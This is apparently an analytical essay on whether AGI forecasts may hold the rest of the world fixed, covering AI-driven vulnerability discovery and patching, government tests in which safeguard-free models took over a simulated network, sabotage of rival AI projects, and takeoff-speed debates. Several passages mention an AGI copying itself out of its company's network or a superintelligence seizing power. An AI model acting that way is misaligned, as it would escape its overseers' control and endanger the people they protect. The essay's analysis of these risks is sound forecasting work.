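Later evidence suggests that AI was finding real flaws in large numbers. In November 2026, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The maintainers of Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). These figures show that developers were repairing flaws on a very large scale, though they don't confirm Anthropic's own count.

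The last step, installing the fix, can take the longest. Hendrycks and colleagues note that operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, sometimes leave software unpatched for years or decades. They may be unable to stop the system for an update, their other equipment may work only with an old version, or the company that made the software may have gone out of business. An AGI could write a replacement for the old program, but engineers would still have to test it and find a safe time to install it. A browser such as Chrome, which gets frequent updates, is much easier to keep secure.

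### An invented example of a backlog

Suppose a company scans its product with a new AI model and finds 600 serious flaws on the first day. It releases patches at a steady rate, and customers take four weeks to install each one. After ten weeks, attackers get a model just as good at finding flaws.

| Patches per week | Last patch released | Average exposure per flaw | Flaws still open when attackers get the model |
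|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Week 30 | 19 weeks | 480 |
| 40 | Week 15 | 11.5 weeks | 360 |
| 200 | Week 3 | 5.5 weeks | 0 |

At 20 patches a week, the average flaw gets a patch after 15 weeks, and customers take another four to install it. By week 10, customers have installed only the 120 patches that came out in the first six weeks, so 480 flaws are still open. Doubling the rate of patching would leave 360 open.

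Writing patches ten times as fast cuts average exposure by less than three-quarters, because customers don't install them any faster. Even if AI wrote all 600 patches on the first day, customers would still be exposed for four weeks. A power company that took three years to install patches would gain very little if they were written faster.

The company is still better off scanning its product, because otherwise all 600 flaws would be open in week 10. It should patch the most dangerous flaws first, so that a partial repair removes a larger share of the risk than of the flaws.

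### How long defenders keep their lead

The ten weeks in the example are a guess, and the real interval depends on how quickly other developers catch up. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on networks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reached a similar level. Attackers may find it easier to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. AISI found that open-weight models lagged 6 to 10 months behind the best models in its 2025 tests and that the gap had since narrowed. It cautioned that future open models might not match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

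Developers can extend the defenders' lead by deciding who gets their most capable models. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough for the public release of a model like Mythos Preview, so it limited access to chosen partners. It also started a programme that lets vetted security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards against cyber misuse. Those safeguards can hinder legitimate work, because a request to test a company's defences may look like a request to break through them.

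Vetting works best for organisations that have security staff and can prove who they are. A small water company with no security team would gain little from direct access to a powerful model, though it might benefit if its software suppliers used one. Developers also have to judge applicants correctly, because a criminal who passed the vetting would get a model with fewer safeguards.

The lead became more important on 1 December 2026, when AISI published the results of its hardest test, in which three OpenAI models had to take over a simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the network had passed a security review and its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI's blog post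 on the test put the median cost at $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error had given the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The result therefore shows how much an attacker might achieve cheaply with a model of this quality without safeguards, but not what an ordinary customer could do with the public version or how the models would perform against an alert security team.

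AISI thought the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. According to OpenAI, one way to meet that standard is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. In response, NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI had changed the risks for every organisation.

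Attacks took longer to increase. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but experts had not seen a comparable rise in attacks by late September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attacks exploited no new weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining cheap open models with software designed to help defenders test their own systems.

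So far, AI seems to have made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, which mainly hurts organisations that neglect basic precautions. Attackers and defenders began changing how they worked before anyone had an AGI. A forecast that assumed AGI would arrive in a world with the software and security practices of 2024 would already be out of date.

### Military adoption

The United States is reorganising part of its military around autonomous weapons. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials wanted to choose its first permanent commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operations by 1 October. Creating such a command requires legislation,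 but the officials wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

The command's main purpose is to get large numbers of cheap drones into use, which does not depend on AGI. But the command would give the Pentagon a headquarters and career paths in robotics, making it easier to adopt more capable AI later. The Pentagon's new procedures for developing software with AI also took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). If an AGI arrived in 2028, the military would probably already have people and rules for using AI to write software and control weapons.

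### Could a lead in AI be decisive?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of military advantage that a state might gain from AI. At the lower level, the state could overpower its rivals without threatening their nuclear weapons, perhaps by disabling their infrastructure with a cyberattack. At the higher level, which they call a "strategic monopoly", it could also stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons. AI might make this possible by locating every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by helping to build an effective missile defence.

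They argue that superintelligence would speed up all military research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. If these copies sped up AI development even tenfold overall, they would make a decade of progress in a year. A rival that started six months behind would soon be behind by years' worth of progress.

The lead would matter soonest in cyber operations, because a state can copy new software onto thousands of machines the same day. It would need much longer to manufacture and test a missile shield or place sensors throughout the oceans. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that the United States failed to build an effective missile shield under its Strategic Defense Initiative during the Cold War, despite heavy spending.

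Drexler adds that military advantage depends on the gap between rivals. He distinguishes "supercapabilities", which are enormous by present standards, from the "superpowers" described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom defines a superpower as an ability that substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of the world, so only one party at a time can have a particular superpower. A state with superintelligent hackers would have a supercapability, but it would not have a superpower if its rivals had superintelligent defenders. A forecast in which one state has superintelligence and every other state stays as it is today assumes this gap without explaining it.

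### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that rivals would not wait to be dominated. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It runs as follows:

1. If a state races to build superintelligence and keeps control of it, the state could dominate its rivals. If it loses control, the AI could threaten everyone.
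2. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project in either case.
3. They can probably do so, because AI projects depend on large data centres and many employees, which are hard to protect.
4. Each state can foresee this, so none of them dares to make an open bid for dominance.

The possible responses range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes are probably unnecessary. Burying a data centre to protect it could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They recommend building data centres far from cities and making clear which actions would provoke which response, to keep a crisis from turning into a wider war. They also want inspections, so that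 rivals can distinguish a race for superintelligence from an ordinary AI service.

One weakness of the theory is that rivals would have to notice the project in time, but software research can advance without visible signs. Outsiders overestimated how much compute Anthropic had used to train its 2026 models, even though many people were watching the company closely. A government trying to judge a secret military project would know less.

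A rival would also find it hard to choose when to act. Anthropic and OpenAI handed more of their research to AI month by month, mostly in public, and no single step marked the start of a bid for dominance. The rival might attack an ordinary business if it acted early, or act too late if it waited for proof.

Sabotage might only cause a delay. The developer could keep copies of its models at other sites, and its researchers would still know how to build them. The developer would also be better prepared for another attack.

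Carrying out the threat would be dangerous too, especially against a nuclear power. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first because of what a rival might build. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

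Finally, the theory depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable, but an AGI's owner would want to use it to secure its own network. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Yet they also want developers to protect their models from terrorists and thieves. States would have to secure their AI projects against criminals but leave the projects open to sabotage by foreign governments, which have far better hackers.

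These problems make a stable standoff doubtful, but they don't make sabotage unlikely. A government might try it even if it expected only a short delay, and the threat of sabotage could make a leading state more cautious. Even if rivals didn't attempt sabotage, they would react to a bid for dominance, perhaps before an AGI existed. Anyone who assumes that the leader could spend two years building superintelligence while other governments did nothing would need to explain why those governments wouldn't act.

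### Drexler's prepared world

Drexler argues that AI could also make the world much safer before a dangerous superintelligence appears. He expects highly capable AI services to come before independent agents with broad goals. People could use those services to prepare, and nothing would oppose the preparations, because the dangerous agent would not exist yet.

Teams of AI systems could first design attacks and defences against one another in simulations. The organisers of these contests could favour the attackers and give the real defences far more resources than they seemed to need. They would then put the defences in place, monitor anyone who might be building dangerous physical capabilities, and block threats as they arose. If a superintelligent agent later tried to seize power, it would face defences that other superintelligent systems had designed with an ample margin of safety.

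Verified software could be part of how AGI spreads to cybersecurity. Mathematicians and programmers can prove that a program does exactly what its specification requires, which rules out whole classes of flaws. In 2019 Drexler pointed to seL4, the core of an operating system, as an existing example. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he predicts that AI will increasingly write code together with its proof. A computer can check such a proof automatically, but the proof covers only what the specification says. An attacker may still get in if the specification leaves out a danger or an employee gives away a password.

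If Drexler is right, assuming that the rest of the world stays the same makes AGI look more dangerous than it would be, because it compares a future attacker with present-day defences. Vitalik Buterin makes a similar argument about defence in his response to *AI 2027*.

The main reply is that attackers would use the years of preparation too. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker loses little if their AI crashes a stranger's server by mistake, but an AI that a hospital allowed to respond to threats by itself might shut down the intensive care unit. Hendrycks and colleagues add that an attacker needs to find only one overlooked flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Verified software would reduce this advantage, but only where people had installed it.

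People often put defences in place late, even when they know how to build them. Formally verified software was already practical when Drexler cited seL4, yet seven years later Mythos Preview could still find thousands of serious flaws in widely used programs. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to longstanding weaknesses, and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Physical defences might take even longer. Drexler acknowledges that the monitoring he proposes would also raise difficult political questions.

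Drexler's later essay allows for governments to adopt defences late. Their analysts could quietly develop defensive plans while governments continue to compete, and leaders could adopt the plans once the danger became obvious. AI might then help to build and deploy the defences much faster than people could today. This could work well for software that its makers update every few weeks, but the operator of an old power station would still have to find a time to shut it down for the upgrade.

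## When a scenario can hold the rest of the world fixed

A forecaster can reasonably imagine an AGI in a world with old power stations, because power stations last for decades. It is much harder to defend assuming that hackers, security software and rival laboratories also stay as they were in 2026. Critics who call such a scenario incoherent may mean that it contradicts itself, that it breaks a known causal link, or only that it is unlikely.

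### Contradictory, unexplained or unlikely

A scenario contradicts itself if its statements cannot all be true together. "A company has an AGI, but no computer can draft a contract" contradicts itself because drafting contracts is one of the mental tasks an AGI can do by definition. "AGI arrives and technology stays exactly the same" does too, because an AGI is technology, but adding "apart from the AGI" removes the contradiction. To prove that the revised scenario is consistent, a forecaster only has to describe one way for all of it to be true, such as the engineers having finished the AGI a minute ago and not yet given it any work.

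A real contradiction in a scenario would badly undermine forecasts based on it. As Williamson explains in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, the orthodox theory of "if" sentences implies that every such sentence is true when its "if" part is impossible. Whales could not have been fish, so both "if whales were fish, they would behave differently" and "if whales were fish, they would behave just the same" count as true. On this theory, a forecaster could start from an impossible AGI scenario and conclude both that AGI would cure cancer and that it would not.

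A scenario breaks a causal link if it contains a cause, leaves out the usual effect and offers nothing that would prevent it. A story in which someone drops a lit match into dry straw and nothing burns is not contradictory, but readers will want to know why. Similarly, a scenario might describe a company that has an AGI, faces strong rivals and can use the system as it likes, yet two years later has neither improved its AI nor secured its network. OpenAI, Anthropic and many security teams already use much weaker systems for this work. The forecaster could explain the omission with a ban or an AGI that refuses, but critics could then ask whether that explanation is believable and what else it would change.

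Showing that a scenario is unlikely is easy and proves little. If a scenario has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The same arithmetic applies to a critic's scenario in which everything changes. Engineers also have good reason to study unlikely events such as reactor meltdowns.

A broken causal link is usually the most serious fault that critics can prove in a scenario. A contradiction would be worse, but contradictions mostly come from careless wording. A low probability matters only when someone uses the scenario as a prediction. Companies tend to use AI to build better AI, but they don't have to, so the causal objection shows only that the scenario is missing an explanation, which the forecaster may be able to supply.

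### Which facts a supposition leaves alone

In David Sanford's example (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Counterfactuals*), a shopper might say that if they had bought one more artichoke this morning, there would have been one for everyone at dinner. The shopper assumes that the number of guests would have stayed the same, which is safe because buying an artichoke does not bring more people to dinner. Philosophers have tried to find a general rule for which facts we may hold fixed when we suppose something false.

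Nelson Goodman worked on this problem in 1947, using the example of a match that nobody has scratched. It seems true that if someone had scratched the match, it would have lit. That conclusion relies on other facts, such as that the match is dry and well made. Chateaubriand (2011) shows what happens if we also keep the fact that the match did not light. A well-made match that doesn't light when scratched must be damp, so we would have to conclude that if someone had scratched this dry match, it would not have been dry.

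Goodman argued that the mistake was to keep the fact that the match stayed unlit. A match can be scratched and stay unlit without contradiction, but this one would have lit if someone had scratched it. We may keep only those facts that the supposition would not make false. Goodman called such facts "cotenable" with the supposition.

Forecasters can make the same mistake with AGI. Suppose a forecaster imagines a company that has an AGI, and keeps two facts from 2026: developers are free to use their AI for research, and nobody has built anything better than an AGI. If owners who are free to improve an AGI would normally try, then having nothing better after a few years implies that the owners weren't free to try, that they all chose not to, or that the research failed. A forecaster who only meant to keep the scenario simple has predicted at least one of these without noticing.

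Chateaubriand points out that Goodman's test is circular. To find out what would happen if someone had an AGI, we need to know which facts would stay the same, and that is itself a question about what would happen if someone had an AGI. So the test cannot settle the dispute by itself, but the two sides can use it to argue about each fact the scenario holds fixed, one at a time.

On David Lewis's account, as MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes summarise it, "If P were true, Q would be true" holds if, among the possible worlds where P is true, Q is true in the one most like ours. At first this seems to favour keeping the rest of the world fixed, since the world with an AGI that is most like 2026 would be 2026 with only the AGI added.

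The philosopher Kit Fine raised a similar problem in 1975. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he pressed it and the wire failed would look much more like ours than a world in ruins, so Lewis's account seemed to imply that pressing the button would have been harmless. Lewis replied by specifying which similarities count. The relevant world matches ours exactly until shortly before the event, when a "small miracle" occurs, such as a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain. After that, everything follows the laws of nature. A failed wire would require a second miracle, and would only make later years look roughly like ours, which counts for little or nothing.

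This reply removes the apparent reason to assume that the world stays the same after AGI arrives. If the owners of an AGI would ordinarily use it for research, we cannot assume they hold back just because that would keep the world more like 2026.

The time before AGI is harder to deal with. A small miracle can make someone press a button, but it cannot put an AGI on a company's servers, because somebody first has to find the method, collect the data and train the model. The smallest change might be that a researcher has a brilliant idea a few months earlier. That world would still contain all the weaker AI of the real 2026. To get an AGI with no strong AI before it, a forecaster would have to change many more years of history.

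More recent accounts of "what if" sentences, surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, use explicit models of cause and effect. In such a model, one can set a variable directly, leave its causes unchanged and follow its effects. For example, pushing a barometer's needle to "storm" doesn't change the weather, but finding the needle already there is a reason to expect rain, because a drop in air pressure probably moved it.

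Imagining an AGI added to today's world is like pushing the needle, and it is a fair way to ask what an AGI would cause. Predicting what the world will be like when someone builds an AGI is more like reading the needle. If we learned that a company had built one in 2030, we would also learn something about 2028 and 2029, such as how good the previous models were and that no government had stopped the project. A forecaster who assumes the world will still be as it was in 2026 ignores that evidence, as well as the many changes that four years would have brought without AGI.

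### One market or all of them

Economists have a similar distinction. A partial-equilibrium analysis follows one market and holds the others fixed, while a general-equilibrium analysis lets every market respond.

Suppose an AGI worker costs $2 an hour to run and can replace an accountant who costs $50. A firm that replaces 100 accountants saves $4,800 an hour. It's reasonable to hold other markets fixed here, because one firm is too small to affect the price of chips. Now suppose there are 100 million office jobs at $50 an hour, and the world's chips can run only 10 million AGI workers. Firms would bid against one another until an AGI worker cost about as much as a person. Most of the accounting firm's saving would then go to the owners of the chips. Later, as manufacturers built more chips, the price of AGI labour would fall, probably along with office wages.

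Partial analysis works well when the change is small compared with the rest of the economy. A better stapler, for example, has little effect outside the market for staplers. An AGI could compete in nearly every market for mental work at once, so a forecast that considers only one of those markets is likely to be wrong even about that market.

### Brooks's newspaper and Drexler's missing machines

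*The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), a magazine version of Brooks's essay, uses an example from the film *Bicentennial Man*. A man sits down to breakfast, served by a walking, talking robot, and picks up a printed newspaper. The film's makers imagined a machine that could pass for a servant, but not that people might get their news another way.

Brooks argues that people who worry about AI make the same mistake. If engineers can eventually build a superintelligence, they will have built many lesser machines first, and people will have had years of experience with them. "We will change our world along the way," he writes, adapting the surroundings and the machines. He concludes that any problems will not be sudden or unexpected.

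The claim about lesser machines has held up well. Brooks doubted in 2017 that AGI research was making progress, and he wrote that programs able to label a photo of people playing Frisbee had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Chatbots now answer such questions easily, so he was wrong about the pace of progress. But that progress produced the kind of intermediate machines he expected.

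Brooks's conclusion that nothing will be sudden does not follow, because people may have years of experience with weaker systems and still be surprised by how quickly the last stage goes. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) went further, citing Brooks for the claim that "we will have time to change course". Whether we will depends on how long the period of weaker systems lasts and whether anyone uses it to change course.

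Drexler criticizes AGI scenarios for leaving out other advanced AI systems. In a 2018 talk, he argued that anything we imagine about advanced AI has to emerge from, or make sense in, the context of the AI development already under way. If researchers found a better method of general learning, developers would "pounce" on it and build it into many kinds of products. A method good enough to produce an AGI would therefore have improved many other systems too.

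One of Drexler's examples is the kind of story in which a powerful AI does something that everybody hates. He quoted a remark by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that these stories assume "superintelligence without common sense". Companies and politicians would pay a lot for AI that predicts how people will react, because it would help them sell products and win votes. An AI planning something drastic, or the people supervising it, could consult such a system first. The stories include a very intelligent machine but leave out this tool, which the same technology would almost certainly have produced. Still, the tool's existence wouldn't guarantee that anyone would consult it, or that the AI would care about the answer.

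In the 2019 report, Drexler claims only that advanced AI services "will (or readily could)" come before superintelligent agents. So a scenario in which people fail to build the security services in time would still be coherent if it explained why they failed.

*AI Prospects*, Drexler's introduction to a later series of essays, criticises "piecemeal analysis", which considers changes one at a time. For example, as robots improve, more firms buy them, which lowers their cost and produces more data for training better robots. Cheaper robots can speed up production of other goods, including military equipment. AI might also make it practical to write software with proven security, which could help rival states verify agreements. An analyst who considered only one of these changes would expect more danger from the military equipment or more trust from the secure software, but could not say how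 a government would act when both were available.

In October 2024, Drexler titled an essay in the series *Incoherent AI scenarios are a threat*, with a subtitle that ends "Incoherence could be lethal". An incoherent scenario could, for example, lead a government to gamble on a race because it expects to be the only one with strong AI. The same government would prefer an agreement if it expected its rivals to have strong AI too.

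*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* compares reading Drexler to learning some economics and then finding a lot of science fiction "hollow", because the parts of the world the author left off the page make too little sense. But a coherent picture can still be wrong. Looking back after four years in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his general model fitted the facts quite well, although language models had turned out very unlike anything he had expected. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he describes his method as assuming that things go well and working backwards to what that would require, and he doesn't present the resulting scenarios as forecasts. This method can show that a good outcome is possible without showing that it is likely.

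### How long different facts would last

Some facts that a scenario holds fixed would already be false when AGI arrived. For example, strong AI would already be used in programming and hacking. Other facts would be true on the first day but could change once people used the AGI, such as how capable the best AI is, how many flaws remain in the owner's software, and what rival companies are working on. These would not all change at once. The owner could start searching its own code for flaws that day, while rivals might not react until they had heard the news and checked it.

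Laws, buildings and habits could stay the same for much longer. Brooks gives good evidence for this in the same essay where he attacks stories that leave the rest of the world unchanged. The US Air Force introduced its current version of the B-52 bomber in 1961 and expected in 2017 to fly it until at least 2040. Factories around the world still rely on a type of controller that dates from 1968. One large manufacturer told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years. He had also seen factory computers running Windows 3.0, which Microsoft released in 1990. Most of this equipment would probably still be there a year after AGI arrived.

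However, an object can stay the same while its importance changes. An old factory controller becomes more dangerous if an AGI can easily find ways to attack it. A patent office could keep all its rules and receive a hundred times as many applications, so a forecaster may assume that the rules will stay the same, but not the length of the queue.

### Checking a scenario with cross-impact balances

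Cross-impact balance analysis is a way to check whether the parts of a scenario are consistent with one another. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed it in 2001, and researchers have used it for questions such as future energy systems and carbon emissions. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes the procedure.

1. Choose the factors that matter, and list a few possible states for each.
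2. Ask experts how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another. They usually answer with a whole number from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).
3. Pick a scenario, which means one state for every factor.
4. For each factor, add up the scores that its possible states receive from the rest of the scenario.
5. The scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state with the highest total. Ties are allowed.

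Weimer-Jehle illustrates this with five acquaintances who can each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent. In one scenario Tom is indifferent, Helen agrees and Max disagrees. Helen's view pushes Tom towards agreement with a score of 3, and Max's pushes him away with a score of 2. Tom should therefore agree, so the scenario is inconsistent. Of the 243 possible combinations, only two are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray hold the same view although neither influences the other directly, which someone looking at each pair separately could easily miss.

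This example applies the method to AGI using invented scores and four factors, each with only two states to keep the example small. The table gives the score towards change, and the score towards no change is the same number with the opposite sign. AGI is assumed to exist, so none of the other factors affect whether it does. The state of security affects none of the other factors.

| If this is the case | Much faster AI research | Rebuilt security | Quick institutions |
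|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI is far below human level | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| AGI exists | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| AI research keeps its old pace | | 0 | 0 |
| AI research is much faster | | +1 | −2 |
| Institutions are slow | 0 | −1 | |
| Institutions are quick | −1 | +1 | |

The −2 reflects the idea that faster research gives legislators and regulators less time to respond to each new system. Quick institutions get a −1 for their effect on research because they might restrict it.

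The scenarios "AGI and no other change" and "AGI with slow institutions" both have an AGI and slow institutions. In the first, AI research continues at its old pace and security is unchanged. In the second, AI research is much faster and people have rebuilt their security.

| Factor | AGI and no other change | AGI with slow institutions |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 3 + 0 = +3, but unchanged: fails | 3 + 0 = +3, and changed: passes |
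| Security | 2 + 0 − 1 = +1, but unchanged: fails | 2 + 1 − 1 = +2, and changed: passes |
| Institutions | 1 + 0 = +1, but unchanged: fails | 1 − 2 = −1, and unchanged: passes |

Only two of the 16 possible scenarios pass on all three factors. One is "AGI with slow institutions", and in the other, AI is far below human level and nothing changes. "AGI and no other change" fails on all three. The facts it holds fixed are consistent with one another but not with AGI, as Goodman's test would lead us to expect.

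The assumption that the rest of the world stays the same fails by a wide margin. Defending it would require lowering AGI's effect on research from +3 to 0, on security from +2 to +1, and on institutions from +1 to 0. An effective ban on AI research might justify the first change but would not justify the other two.

The success of "AGI with slow institutions" is much more fragile because it depends on the score of −2 for the effect of faster research on institutions. If that score were 0, the institutions' total would be +1, and they would have to be quick. If it were −1, the total would be 0, and both slow and quick institutions would pass. We can't use the method to determine which score is right, but it shows exactly where people disagree.

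The method also leaves out time. In a consistent scenario, nothing pushes any factor into a different state, but an inconsistent scenario could still exist for a day or a month before the pressures changed it. Researchers have extended the method to deal with this, as in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023). *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses an extended version that covers 2025 to 2050 and can include sudden shocks.

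The think tank Centre for Future Generations used a simpler check when it wrote its scenarios for advanced AI between August 2024 and April 2025. Its staff chose nine yes-or-no factors, such as whether AI could speed up AI research at least threefold, which gave 512 possible combinations. They then ruled out pairs and triplets of answers that they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the remaining combinations into about ten scenarios.

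Discarding one pair of answers removes a quarter of the combinations, so the reasons for discarding it matter. The Centre ruled out worlds with an escalating AI race between the United States and China but no automated AI research, because it thought governments would not give AI such priority without the gains from that research. This is a causal claim that people could dispute. The Centre also left out worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. It said these were not unlikely, but that worlds with misuse were more useful for policy. Readers who saw only that these worlds were missing might wrongly conclude that they were impossible.

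### When the assumption is useful

Holding the world fixed is a good way to isolate one effect. Suppose that AGI in the hands of attackers would cause five times as many successful break-ins if defences stayed the same, and that AGI in the hands of defenders would prevent 80% of break-ins if attacks stayed the same. Both estimates could be correct, and a bank could use the first to judge how badly it needs better defences. But if both sides have AGI and the effects simply multiply, the number of break-ins doesn't change (5 × 0.2 = 1). Predicting a fivefold rise from the first estimate would be a mistake, because that estimate leaves out the defenders' use of AGI.

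Expert surveys use a narrower version of the assumption. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked published AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming that scientific activity continued without major negative disruption. Respondents therefore didn't have to estimate the chance of a world war before answering. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would reach this level by 2047.

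That figure is out of date as a guide to timing, but it shows how a condition can get lost. If there was a 20% chance of a disruption serious enough to prevent such machines by 2047, the overall chance would have been 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The condition excludes only setbacks, so a respondent could expect weaker AI to transform the economy long before 2047 and still answer the question. Anyone who uses the survey's date but imagines the machines arriving in the world of 2023 is adding an assumption the researchers didn't make.

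The assumption that the rest of the world stays the same can even work as a forecast over a short enough period. A forecast of whether a new AGI could copy itself out of the company's network tonight can take the network as it is now. But a forecast of whether the AGI could dominate a country within two years has to account for what its owners, their rivals and several governments might do in that time.

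A scenario can hold the rest of the world fixed only until the first change that would affect its answer. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week of such a change, such as a rival releasing an equally capable system. The chance of getting through four weeks without one is 0.95^4, or 81%, but the chance of getting through a year is only 7%. If AI advanced so fast that the decisive events happened in the first month, the forecaster might need the assumption to hold only for those four weeks.

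## How fast AI advances compared with how fast the world adapts

The best defence of the unchanged-world assumption is that the rest of the world would barely change if AI advanced fast enough. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in a month, inside one laboratory that told nobody, no legislature would have passed a law about it by then, and rivals might not know that anything had happened.

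The defence relies on the claim that people with an AGI would use it to build stronger AI. The jump to superintelligence is short because thousands of copies of the AGI are working on their successor. If the owners rented the AGI out instead, the jump would take years, and the world would change in that time.

But a month after the AGI arrives, the system in the unchanged world is a superintelligence, so this scenario can't show a forecaster what human-level AI would do over the next five years. A fast jump to superintelligence also preserves the world only as it is on the day the AGI arrives. For that to be the world of 2026, AI would also have to reach human level suddenly, from roughly where it is now.

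### Fast in one place, or fast everywhere

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson debated it in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected a sudden, local jump. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) summarises the typical version of this scenario, in which a small team with very little compute builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months.

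Yudkowsky argued from human evolution that a modest change in design can make an enormous difference to what a mind can do. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same kinds of parts, yet only people build spacecraft. An AI could also improve the system that makes the improvements, which evolution never could. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile, where a tiny increase in the number of neutrons each fission sets off can turn a fading reaction into a growing one.

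Hanson agreed that growth might become extraordinarily fast, and thought the world economy could one day double within weeks, but he doubted that the gains would go to one team. Farming and industry each sped up economic growth enormously, and the gains spread across many people and places. Hanson expected AI to improve through many separate innovations, which teams would buy, copy and steal from one another. A project that started slightly ahead would still get most of its improvements from others.

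If Hanson is right, fast AI progress is not enough to justify assuming that the rest of the world stays the same. In an economy that doubled in a month, factories, prices and weapons would be changing at the same time as AI. Speed therefore supports the assumption only if the jump in AI is also confined to one place.

### Whether weaker AI changes the world first

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that slightly weaker AI would transform the world before superintelligence arrived. He reasoned that someone would probably build an AI that was good at research before anyone built one that was superb at it, and that the earlier AI would already be valuable enough for people to use it widely. Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled in a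 single year.

Doubling world output in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3%, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes 23 years. Christiano called his view "slow takeoff", but it would involve faster growth than the world has ever seen, and that growth would begin before superintelligence. A scenario that assumes an unchanged world would leave out this period.

He also answered the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so that ability could appear suddenly once other changes had made it possible. AI developers constantly look for useful abilities, so they will usually find and sell a weak version of one before a strong version.

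The researcher Ben Garfinkel criticised what he called the "brain in a box" scenario in a 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In this scenario, the world stays much as it is, with only narrow AI in use, until one laboratory suddenly has a system that can do nearly everything. Garfinkel thought that the classic arguments for AI risk relied heavily on this scenario but gave little detailed support for it. If general ability emerged gradually instead, people would see weaker systems misbehave and have a chance to correct the problem. The first very capable system would also face others nearly as capable. Garfinkel did not claim to have ruled out a sudden jump, but he thought its defenders had not done enough to show that it was likely.

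### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

By 2025, most AI safety researchers expected language models to improve fairly smoothly until they reached superintelligence. Steven Byrnes does not think language models will ever reach it. He expects superintelligence to come from an undiscovered method that works more like the human brain.

Byrnes points to the brain as evidence that such a method exists. Its learning algorithm has to be simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify, and brains with the same basic design invented farming, science and computers. He guesses that a human-level system using this method could be trained and run on something like one consumer gaming chip. He estimates that getting from the first signs of promise to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research, and between zero and two calendar years. It might even happen within a single training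 run.

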